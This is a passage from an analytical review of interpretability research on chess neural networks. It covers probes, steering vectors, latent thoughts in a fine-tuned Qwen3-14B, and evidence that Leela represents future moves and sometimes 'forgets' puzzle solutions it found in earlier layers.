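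They built edits from these features in two ways. One was to train a linear probe on the features and convert its weights back into a vector in the residual stream. The other was to take the average features when a piece was on a square and subtract the average when it wasn't. Even before editing, the probes on these features read the board with a best accuracy of only 88%, compared with 95% for probes on the original activations.

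The autoencoder edits barely worked. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 88% for the ordinary probes and 41% for the autoencoders, but the model also scores 41.0% on the altered board without any edit. With more than 400,000 test cases, the improvement over that baseline is statistically clear, but Davis and colleagues judge it too small to be useful.

They attribute the failure mainly to how autoencoders learn. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features, so a feature may combine unrelated facts about the board if that reduces the error. They consider lost information a less likely cause, although replacing the activations with the reconstruction makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

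This result applies to two particular ways of building an edit. Jiao and colleagues used a different one, turning individual features up or down, when they improved Maia-2's moves at low rating settings. Davis and colleagues also don't report trying other strengths for the autoencoder edits, although the earlier experiments showed that an edit's effect can depend heavily on its strength. Linear probes were clearly better here, but the same autoencoders might still do well if used differently.

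### Estimating the player's strength

A move-text model trained on games by players of many levels can predict the next move better if it estimates how good the players are. To look for such an estimate, Karvonen trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe's average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 on an untrained model. The gap is modest partly because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess is rarely far off.

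Karvonen then trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% of the time on a copy with random weights. It was most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board was easiest to decode three quarters of the way through the model. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board and possible moves in parallel with its estimate of skill, which then influences the choice of move near the end.

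To test this, Karvonen added a skill vector to the activations throughout each game. He computed the vector either as the difference between the probe's weights for high and low skill or as the difference between average activations in games by strong and weak players. The second version did better, so the table shows its results. The scores come from 5,000 games per setting against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which he rates at about 1300, and count a draw as half a win.

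| Model and opening | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves first | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

A score s corresponds to a rating difference of 400 · log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) points. By this formula, adding the vector raises the larger model's rating by about 230 points after a scrambled opening, but only about 23 in games from the normal start. Subtracting the vector in games from the normal start lowers the rating by about 490 points.

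Karvonen's explanation for the large gain is that games with 20 random moves look like games between weak players. A model trained to predict what comes next should predict weak moves in such games, even if it could find better ones. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill, which fits this explanation. There may be little to gain in games from the normal starting position, because the average player in the training data is rated 1690, which is above the model's level.

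The vector recovers about half of what the larger model loses when the opening is scrambled (26.5 of 52.9 percentage points). The remaining loss may be because the model is worse at unfamiliar positions, or a better edit might recover more. The gain of 2.7 points from the normal start is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It may still be an overestimate, because Karvonen reports the best result from several choices of layer and strength.

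### Skill estimate or general quality signal?

The vector might represent an estimate of the players' strength, which the model uses to imitate them, or a more general signal that makes good moves more likely. Either would raise the win rate.

Karvonen's skill vector may not represent skill itself. Like the bishop-pair vector in the first section, it includes everything that tends to differ between the two sets of games, here those of stronger and weaker players. By turn 25, weaker players have probably left more pieces undefended and reached more lopsided positions. A vector that represents "this is a normal, balanced game" could therefore improve the model's play after a scrambled opening without containing any estimate of a player's rating.

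The losses from subtracting the vector do little to distinguish these possibilities, because almost any disturbance can make a chess model play worse. Karvonen required more than 98% of the edited models' moves to be legal, but a model can play very badly without breaking the rules. The gains are better evidence, since a random disturbance is unlikely to more than double a model's score.

The 99.4% result is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because the probe could only output "low" or "high" and was trained on ordinary games. An unusual position could push the activations towards "low" for reasons unrelated to skill, much as Chess960 positions can cause errors in a probe trained on standard chess.

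A more direct test would measure whether adding the vector helps the model predict the moves of players rated above 2050, and whether subtracting it helps the model predict the moves of players rated below 1550, including their mistakes. If the vector were a general quality signal, the first result would be more likely than the second. Another test could check whether the vector helps the model track the board in scrambled games, which could raise the win rate without changing any estimate of skill. Karvonen measured wins and legal moves, which aren't enough to answer either question.

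Networks that receive the rating as an input offer a useful comparison. Maia-3 represents a rating k as a point on a line between two learned vectors:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

Raising the rating by 100 points therefore adds 0.02 · (e_strong − e_weak) to this input, which has the same form as adding a steering vector. The direction represents skill by design, though, because the network was trained on moves labelled with the players' ratings.

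In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman removed Maia-3's attention heads one at a time, at different skill ratings, to see which layers mattered most for a given move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that affected a forking move increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, in a network with eight. It also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders, even though these became less likely. The skill input therefore changes how Maia-3 computes the scores of bad moves, in addition to raising the scores of good ones.

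This supports the view that a single direction can represent skill and affect play broadly, but it doesn't show that Karvonen's direction is of the same kind. His explanation is still the more natural one, because the model's training favors estimating skill and the vector helps most in games where the skill probe gives its lowest estimates. The evidence that the vector affects the quality of play is much stronger than the evidence that it represents a player's rating.

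### Silent reasoning steps

Deleting a piece from a model's activations can change its move even though the text still contains the piece. By contrast, Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, reports that replacing entire internal vectors made almost no difference in a different kind of chess model.

The model is a version of Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model. Its input is a line of text giving the contents of every square, so it doesn't need to infer the board from earlier moves. Kshirsagar first trained it to write an explanation followed by a move. A second stage of training replaced the first two parts of the explanation with four "latent thoughts", which the model produces by feeding its final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal and strong moves, which raised the share of legal moves from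 48% to 61% on 100 test positions. The model still matched Stockfish's top move only 9–10% of the time.

Kshirsagar found little sign that latent thoughts contain information about the position. Researchers often describe latent thoughts as a scratchpad on which a model works out its answer, which implies that they should contain such information and that changing them should affect the move. At each of the four steps, however, the vectors for different boards were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. The Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates what word a model's activations are leading towards, identified the next piece in written explanations about 94% of the time, but its output on the latent thoughts was mostly incoherent.

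The high similarity doesn't rule out information about the board. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part and a board-specific part, and that the shared part and the board-specific parts of different vectors are all perpendicular to one another. With a similarity of 0.992, the board-specific part would be about 9% as long as the whole vector. A trained probe might read a part of that size, but Kshirsagar didn't train one on the latent thoughts.

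To test whether any such information matters, Kshirsagar replaced or removed the thoughts in five ways and compared each with an undisturbed run. The table gives the results on 100 positions before reinforcement learning and on 1,000 positions after it.

| In place of the four thoughts | Legal before | Legal after | Readable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors (no change) | 48% | 56.7% | 100.0% |
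| One average vector for every board | 48% | 56.5% | 100.0% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Nothing, with the four steps removed | 44% | 54.7% | 100.0% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zeros | 1% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

Neither an average vector, which removes everything specific to the board, nor random vectors had a detectable effect on the share of legal moves. Removing the steps altogether lowered that share by two percentage points in the larger test, a small but statistically significant drop. The model apparently gets the necessary information from the board description, which remains in the prompt throughout.

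Zeros, an input the model never received in training, seem mostly to stop it from giving a usable answer at all, so the collapse with zeros is not strong evidence that the thoughts matter. After reinforcement learning, only 19.0% of the answers in that test contained a readable move, but about 59% of those moves were legal, close to the usual rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the readable answers may have come from easier positions.

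Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning changed the model's weights so that it played legal moves more often and became more robust to disruption, but did not teach it to read the thoughts. The first part of this conclusion is well supported. The evidence for greater robustness comes mainly from the test with zeros, where 1% of the model's moves were legal before reinforcement learning and 9% afterwards, on the same 100 positions. Each version of the model was trained only once, so another run might give different figures.

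The model might also replace one legal move with another, which a check of legality alone would miss. Kshirsagar tested for this on the 100 positions after reinforcement learning. By Kshirsagar's count, the model gave the same legal move as in the undisturbed run 92% of the time with the average vector and 82% of the time with the four steps removed. Small numerical differences between runs may account for some of the remaining 8%, because the undisturbed model scored 61% in one run and 58% in another.

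## Does Leela use the future moves that can be decoded from it?

A probe can look for the move a player will make after the opponent's reply, just as it can look for a mate threat, because both depend on the current position. The future move is harder to find than the concepts in earlier sections, because finding it normally means working through the moves in between. Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in Leela's network, with the engine's search switched off, and tested whether they affect the move the network chooses now.

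Each player's turn counts as a separate move, so the "first move" is the one the network is about to choose, the "second move" is the opponent's reply, and the "third move" is the network's next move.

### One vector for each square

The version of Leela in this study has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The residual stream for each of the 64 squares holds 768 numbers. Every layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of sending and receiving squares. Any square can receive information from any other, whereas a word in a typical language model can receive it only from earlier words.

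After the last layer, the network gives the move from square s to square t the score

score(s → t) = a(h_s) · b(h_t)

where h_s and h_t are the final vectors for the two squares, and a and b are small neural networks. A softmax over the legal moves turns these scores into probabilities. By the last layer, any reason to play a knight to g6 therefore has to be present in the vector for g6 or in the vector for the square the knight comes from. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store future moves in a similar way, on the squares those moves involve.

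Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to need only the current one, because they planned to alter board positions and could not easily invent a matching history for each. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Many positions don't require a player to look ahead, so the researchers began with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a recorded principal variation. Early experiments on such puzzles gave noisy results. In a post about the project, Jenner attributes the noise to many of the puzzles being easy to solve by pattern matching.

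The researchers then used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because when Leela fails a puzzle, the researchers cannot tell which of many wrong lines it might represent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because if the opponent had several good replies, there would be no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting puzzles and did not tune them on their experimental results.

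The small network also helped to select the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the small network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2 (a drop in probability from 10% to 8.3%, for example). They also rejected changes that greatly improved the player's position, since the winning move might then lose probability only because the player could now capture an undefended queen, for example. From the remaining boards, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

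Patching with these boards targets whatever Leela detects and the small network misses. It also makes large effects on future squares more likely. A change that ruins a combination without looking important will often do so by ruining a later move, so the two boards will tend to differ in the information that matters for that move. The experiments can show how Leela handles such information when the best move depends on it, but not how often that happens in ordinary play.

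### A knight sacrifice on g6

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, delivering checkmate. Without the rook move, White would have given up a knight for nothing, so the first move is good only because of the third.

The altered board differs from the original on h6, where a piece would stand between a rook on h4 and the king. The researchers patched activations from the altered board into Leela's forward pass on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, the patch had the largest effect on h6. In a middle layer, it had the largest effect on h4, where the rook will land two turns later, even though h4 is the same on both boards. In a late layer, it had the largest effect on g6, from which the network computes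 the knight move's score.

Averages over the whole dataset follow the same sequence. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, which would take its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would take the probability from 50% to 37%. The third move's target had more than three times that effect, even though the comparison used the most influential of the 61 squares in each puzzle.

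The effect of intervening varies greatly between puzzles. In the podcast interview *38.3*, Jenner told Filan (2024) that some puzzles show almost no effect, while in others a very small intervention lowers the probability Leela gives the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10% or less. The researchers could explain many of the exceptions after looking at them, but Jenner conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

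Patching the target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect when that square differs from the target squares of the first and third moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and because hiding the opponent's best reply from the network wouldn't make the first move look any worse. They are also unsure why the third move's target square matters so much more than the square the piece comes from.

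### Heads that link the two moves

If information on h4 affects the choice of a knight move to g6, some part of the network must carry it from h4 to g6. The researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

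Setting that weight alone to zero lowered the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to cut a 50% probability to about 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target dominates after layer 12. However, removing the weight had a smaller effect in nearly 90% of puzzles, so it can't be the only way the network connects the two moves.

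The result for L12H12 also depends on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first move and the reply land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, most of the study's effects were similar but weaker. For L12H12, however, the comparison reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one between the two targets. The head may do something different in those positions.

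Other heads follow the way pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 "knight heads", whose attention links squares a knight's move apart, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They suspected that these heads help determine what a piece would do after reaching its future square. They tested this on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, by stopping the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of its target square. If the third move was a rook to h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads from sending information from h4 to any square except the rook's current one. They kept that connection so that the network could still register the rook move itself.

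Blocking the heads for the type of piece due to arrive at the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other types of piece, or at a random square, had little effect. The comparison between piece types is the most informative specificity control in the study. If the target were simply an important square in general, blocking the bishop heads there should do about as much damage as blocking the rook heads.

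The control doesn't fully establish that the network treats the rook's arrival as a future event. A rook head links h4 with h8 because they lie on the same file, whether or not a rook is about to move there. The experiment shows that rook connections around h4 affect the decision to sacrifice the knight, and look-ahead is the natural explanation.

### Reading the third move from the activations

To decode the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares instead of reading one fixed set of activations. The probability it gives to square y as the third move's target is

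P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y((U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) + c)

Here t₁ is the first move's target square, which the researchers take from Leela's own output, and h_y and h_{t₁} are the vectors for squares y and t₁ at the probed layer. The learned matrices U and V each reduce 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned bias. In the example, the probe is given g6 as the first move's target, scores all 64 squares against it, and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, then predicts which square the piece will come from.

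This probe applies the same U to every square, whereas Karvonen's board probes had separate weights for each. It can therefore succeed only if the activations mark the third move's target similarly wherever it is on the board. Its form copies how a head calculates its attention weights, because L12H12 had already shown a link between these two squares.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It was most accurate after layer 12, where it identified the third move's target square 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, its accuracy was 15%. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the untrained network's activations contain some information about likely squares.

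The probe can reach 92% accuracy only because the researchers selected puzzles that Leela solves and in which the opponent's reply is close to forced. The comparison with a random network also doesn't test whether the probe is picking up vulnerable squares rather than a sequence of moves. In a puzzle with a forced win, the third move's target is usually the square where the opponent is most vulnerable, and a network could represent such squares without representing the moves that lead there. Probing the small network that fails these puzzles would help to test this. If the probe did nearly as well there, its success on Leela would be weak evidence of look-ahead.

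### Do the probe and the interventions concern the same information?

The probe can decode the third move, and the interventions show that the network uses something on that move's target square. Neither experiment directly tests whether Leela uses the decoded move. Jenner described the two experiments to Filan as "basically separate".

Patching h4 replaces all 768 of its numbers. These may encode whether Black guards h4, which pieces can reach it and which lines pass through it, as well as any sign that a rook will move there. The probe uses only 32 combinations of these numbers. Leela's choice of the best move could depend entirely on information outside those combinations, as in the first section's two-number network.

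The researchers tried subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. This often made Leela play worse, but Jenner said that random changes had similarly large effects, so the result doesn't show that Leela relies on this direction in particular. The researchers also had no result in which adding vectors from the probe made Leela choose a particular different move. Davis and colleagues came closer to this with the board position. They edited a move-text model's internal representation of the board to rearrange two black pawns, and the model's preferred move changed to fit.

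The attention head L12H12 partly links the two kinds of evidence. Leela computes the head's attention weights from pairs of square vectors, using the same kind of formula as the probe, plus an extra term that depends on the whole board. According to Jenner and colleagues, the part that matches the probe's formula is enough to identify the third move's target square. So at least one component responds to something that marks that square, and removing that component's output changes Leela's output. The probe may still rely on different directions from the head, since the researchers trained the probe from scratch to predict the answer as well as possible.

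A more direct test would patch only the 32 combinations that the probe reads on h4, then patch everything on h4 except those. If the best move became less likely only in the first case, the network would be using the information that the probe decodes. A stronger test would transfer the mark of a third move from h4 to another square and check whether Leela prefers a first move that prepares for a third move to that square.

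Until someone does this, the evidence for future moves belongs at the middle of the three levels, though it has better controls than most findings there. The interventions change the probability of the best move, and their effect depends on the right square and type of piece, but they have not steered Leela towards a different plan.

### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Counting both players' moves, the seventh is the player's fourth, six turns after the current position. Cruz reused the 22,500 puzzles and added about 2,200 that last seven moves. The paper gives two of the thresholds for the original puzzles as 5% and 70%, while Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%.

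The results depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. Cruz patched a future move's target square and compared the effect across three patterns, each covering that move and the two before it.

| Where three successive moves land | Typical case | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| Twice on one square, then on a new one | The opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and the player strikes elsewhere | Strong |
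| On three different squares | The opponent replies without capturing the piece that moved | Moderate |
| On one square, then twice on another | The player captures the piece that made the reply | Weak |

This order holds for the third and fifth moves and roughly for the seventh, which suggests that Leela handles similar patterns similarly whether they come sooner or later in a line. In some puzzles, head L12H12 carries information straight from the fifth move's target to the first move's target, which supports this. Cruz also found exceptions, including one group of puzzles in which the head seems to do something else entirely.

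No one head accounts for all of this behaviour. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in other lines. In puzzles where the first three moves land on three different squares, patching any single head has little effect.

The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's target has a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, but patching the seventh move's target has only a small one. In the group that Cruz examined most closely, a probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate on Leela than on a random network. The evidence therefore strongly supports Cruz's conclusion that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" only as far as the fifth move (the player's third), and supports it weakly for the seventh (the player's fourth).

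The opponent's moves can be decoded from Leela, but Leela has not been shown to use them. Probes predicted the squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, though the fourth was harder to predict than the player's own fifth. Patching those squares had no significant effect in any group where they were distinct from the player's squares. It would still be surprising if Leela did not use the opponent's reply, because the reply decides whether a combination works. The network may combine the reply with the player's next move on the square of that next move, where patching does have an effect.

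### More than one line

Jenner and colleagues distinguish look-ahead, which may follow a single line, from search, which compares several, and they tested only look-ahead. Cruz looked for signs of search in 609 puzzles, strictly filtered from more than four million. In each puzzle, Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and both led to a fairly predictable reply and third move. The player's first and third moves in the two lines went to four different squares, and the main line did not end in checkmate.

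Each of the two moves begins a different line. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, and this happened in both directions. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

Part of this effect comes from the softmax, which makes the move probabilities sum to 1. If moves A and B each have 50% and an intervention lowers B's score by 1, A rises to 73% even though A's own score hasn't changed. A's gain is therefore not separate evidence that Leela compares the outcomes of the two lines. The experiment does suggest that Leela stores information about two possible third moves in the same forward pass and uses each to score the first move that leads to it. However, each reported group has only 36 to 111 puzzles, and the two first moves were often not evenly matched.

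Jenner described a more telling but informal test to Filan. It used a few hand-made positions in which either of two first moves began a mating sequence. Leela's value output still indicated a win after an intervention against one of these moves, but not after interventions against both, which lowered the value by more than the two separate effects combined. This is how a network would behave if it represented the fact that either mate is enough to win. The researchers never tested this systematically because positions with two such mates are hard to find automatically.

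Cruz also found that L12H12 often links the squares of the puzzle's correct line even when Leela ranks another move higher. Evidently, information about the best line can move through the network without determining which move Leela chooses. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which the decoded solution isn't the move Leela plays.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

A commenter on Jenner's post objected that Leela could produce all of these results by recognising patterns that span several moves. In the knight sacrifice, it might have learned that a knight move to g6 is promising when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Further training would teach it when the mate fails, for example when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the file, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned this pattern would also need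 information about h4, so patching that square would hurt it just as much.

The objection concerns how general Leela's computation is, not whether Leela uses information about future squares. A player who calculates can check an unfamiliar combination by following the moves, but a pattern recogniser needs examples similar enough to the new position. According to the commenter, a network might have general circuits for whether a bishop can reach h6 and still misjudge the sacrifice if it had never been trained on a case where such a block spoils the mate.

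Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead are two ends of a spectrum. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, then for their mirror image, then learn more generally that the h7 pawn can't safely capture on g6 because that would open the file. Each step covers more positions with the same mechanism, and Jenner would place Leela somewhere in the middle. The main evidence for generality is that the same attention heads matter across a broad range of puzzles. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to similar patterns at different distances also supports this, but the head's dependence on sacrifices and checkmates suggests that the mechanism is fairly specialised.

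The commenter proposed separating the two by training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one type of mate removed from the examples for the second task. A network that looks ahead could still predict such a mate, because it would have learned to choose the right moves and could assess where they lead. Jenner expected this to work for a narrow type of mate but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. If the two outputs shared most of the network, success might have an explanation other than looking ahead, because the mate output could draw on patterns learned for choosing moves. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network without selected positions, which shows that experiments of this kind are practical, at least on small networks.

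Jenner and colleagues' claim is compatible with much of the objection. They say that Leela represents specific future moves and that these representations affect its choice. They acknowledge that they can't describe the algorithm. Leela might start with a desirable mate and look for a move that prepares it, or start with candidate moves and assess what follows each. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), covered in a later section, investigates Leela's computation with sparse features.

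Simple heuristics about the current position are a less convincing explanation. A rule such as "knight checks near the king are often good" doesn't explain why the landing square of a later rook move matters more than any of 61 others, or why rook heads matter there when bishop heads don't. But this argument applies only to the kind of positions in the study, which are difficult and forcing and mostly involve sacrifices. Jenner reports that the same mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and notes that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal ones.

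### When a move-text model settles on a move

There is much less evidence about look-ahead in models that learn only from written games. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024), examined the 12-layer model that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained on games in coordinate notation. They applied the model's final output step to the activations after each layer, to see what it would predict if it stopped there. In one example, the model had to predict where a bishop on c1 would move. Its final prediction, e3, already ranked first after layer 2.

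Over 1,000 games, the median cosine similarity between the intermediate and final predictions reached 0.92 by layer 9. The early layers often ranked several plausible moves near the top, but the model's final first choice typically emerged only in the last three layers. Davis and Sukthankar could not determine what the last five layers do. They suggest that these layers contribute to long-term strategy, but they did not test this.

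These results show how many layers the model needs to settle on a move, so they don't provide an estimate of how many moves it looks ahead. A familiar opening move could appear in an early layer without any planning, and a choice between two ordinary moves could remain close until the last layer. The games in the study were also cut off after ten moves, counting both sides, and human players mostly know such early moves by heart.

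Jenner suggested to Filan that researchers could test whether language models trained on chess moves use their internal representation of the board to plan. This would be harder than the work on Leela, which receives the position directly. Researchers would first have to find that representation with a probe, and any errors in the probe would affect the search for future moves.

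## Do threats and king safety drive Leela's choice of move?

Cruz found that information about a puzzle's solution can move through Leela's network even when Leela ranks another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of such puzzles to find out why Leela prefers the other move. The first version of their study, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (August 2025), described how the favoured move changes from layer to layer. The latest version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds the explanation that Leela's last layers favour safe moves over risky ones that win. The evidence relies on Stockfish 8's terms for threats and king safety, which McGrath and colleagues had tried to decode from AlphaZero.

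### Reading a move from every layer

Leela computes move probabilities only after its last layer. To get probabilities from earlier layers, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to activations from partway through the network. Davis and Sukthankar had used the same method on a move-text model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains that in most language models, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit lens is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero.

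Leela's network also rescales the residual stream after every addition:

h_new = LayerNorm(a · h + f(h))

Here f is an attention or feed-forward step, a is a constant, and LayerNorm centres and rescales the vector before applying a learned scale and offset. To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in every later layer, kept the learned scales and dropped the offsets. They then fed the vectors for all 64 squares into the usual policy output. Keeping the offsets instead changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

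Unlike a probe, this readout has no weights of its own to train, so it can't learn to find the right move. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) argues that a correct readout is also more meaningful than a successful probe, because the information lies along a direction that the network later decodes. A wrong readout is harder to interpret because, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may rely on information that never ranks highly in such a readout.

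The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. In a tournament between the readouts, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, but only to 1117 by layer 11. It then rose to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The correlation between each layer's ranking of moves and the final ranking is negative at first and stays low until about layer 12, whereas the corresponding correlation in GPT-2 language models rises almost steadily.

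### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In the paper's main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate. The table gives the probability, in percent, of this move and four others.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
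| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7 | 59.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8 | 25.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The final output prefers to retreat the queen, although Stockfish evaluates both retreats as leaving Black almost five pawns behind.

The right move already ranks first at layer 0, but this is weak evidence that the network has solved the puzzle, because layer 0 also gives high probabilities to two losing queen captures and may simply favour captures. Layer 12 is more convincing, since the losing captures have almost no probability there and the winning one has risen to 88.3%. A forgotten puzzle needs a correct readout from only one intermediate layer, so the set probably includes some lucky guesses. It also includes near ties, such as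 a puzzle where a winning queen sacrifice has 57.0% at layer 13 but is second in the final output, by 36.0% to 36.1%.

For their main experiments, the researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. But they also kept "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer ranked the right first move highest and the final output did not. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones for comparison. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

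### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests of the look-ahead mechanism from the previous section on these puzzles and found that it mostly still works. This makes a failure of the mechanism a less likely explanation.

In forgotten puzzles, probes decoded the target square of the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on randomly initialised networks were also less accurate for forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, activation patching on that square caused a larger drop in the log-odds of the correct move than 95% of the patches applied to random squares.

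The third test cut the attention weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, cutting that weight lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The researchers also tested whether this link helps the penultimate layer find the solution. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the one weight removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the others. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds because information can also travel by other routes.

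Leela computes the solution, but other influences on its choice of move outweigh it. This account is more accurate than Sandmann and colleagues' conclusion that the model doesn't use the solution. Cutting the link affects the final output, so the future move must still raise the right move's probability there, but the increase is too small to make it Leela's choice. A concept can therefore be decodable and affect the output without determining which move Leela chooses.

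The network's value output is another reason to be cautious about saying that the network has solved these puzzles. On average, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning a forgotten puzzle, compared with 63.0% for a solved one. After the correct move, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. The value output therefore usually detects the win one move later, but in the original position it matches the policy in indicating that the player is probably not winning.

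### The training target

Leela's policy learns to match how often the search visits each move during self-play, not to solve puzzles. If the search also favors safe moves in these positions, the network might be doing what it was trained to do.

To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search with its original settings on every puzzle. On forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. If these positions had occurred in training, the objective would have pushed the network towards the solution, so the objective isn't the cause.

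The penultimate layer was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer usually improves the policy, but not in the forgotten puzzles. The researchers suggest that the network has learned a preference that works well in ordinary training positions and applies it where it is harmful. It presumably learned this preference because a safe move is best in far more positions than a sacrifice is.

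In actual play, the search corrects most of these errors. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the full engine plays the correct first move when it uses the policy from either the last or the penultimate layer. When the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the policy's first choice.

| Puzzles and policy | 1 position | 8 positions | 32 positions | 128 positions | 2,048 positions |
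|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, last layer | 0.0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 99.1 |
| Forgotten, penultimate layer | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 99.3 |
| Solved, last layer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Solved, penultimate layer | 76.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The search succeeds because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, where the value output usually indicates a win. A low policy probability for the sacrifice delays this because early visits go to other moves.

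### A shift towards safety

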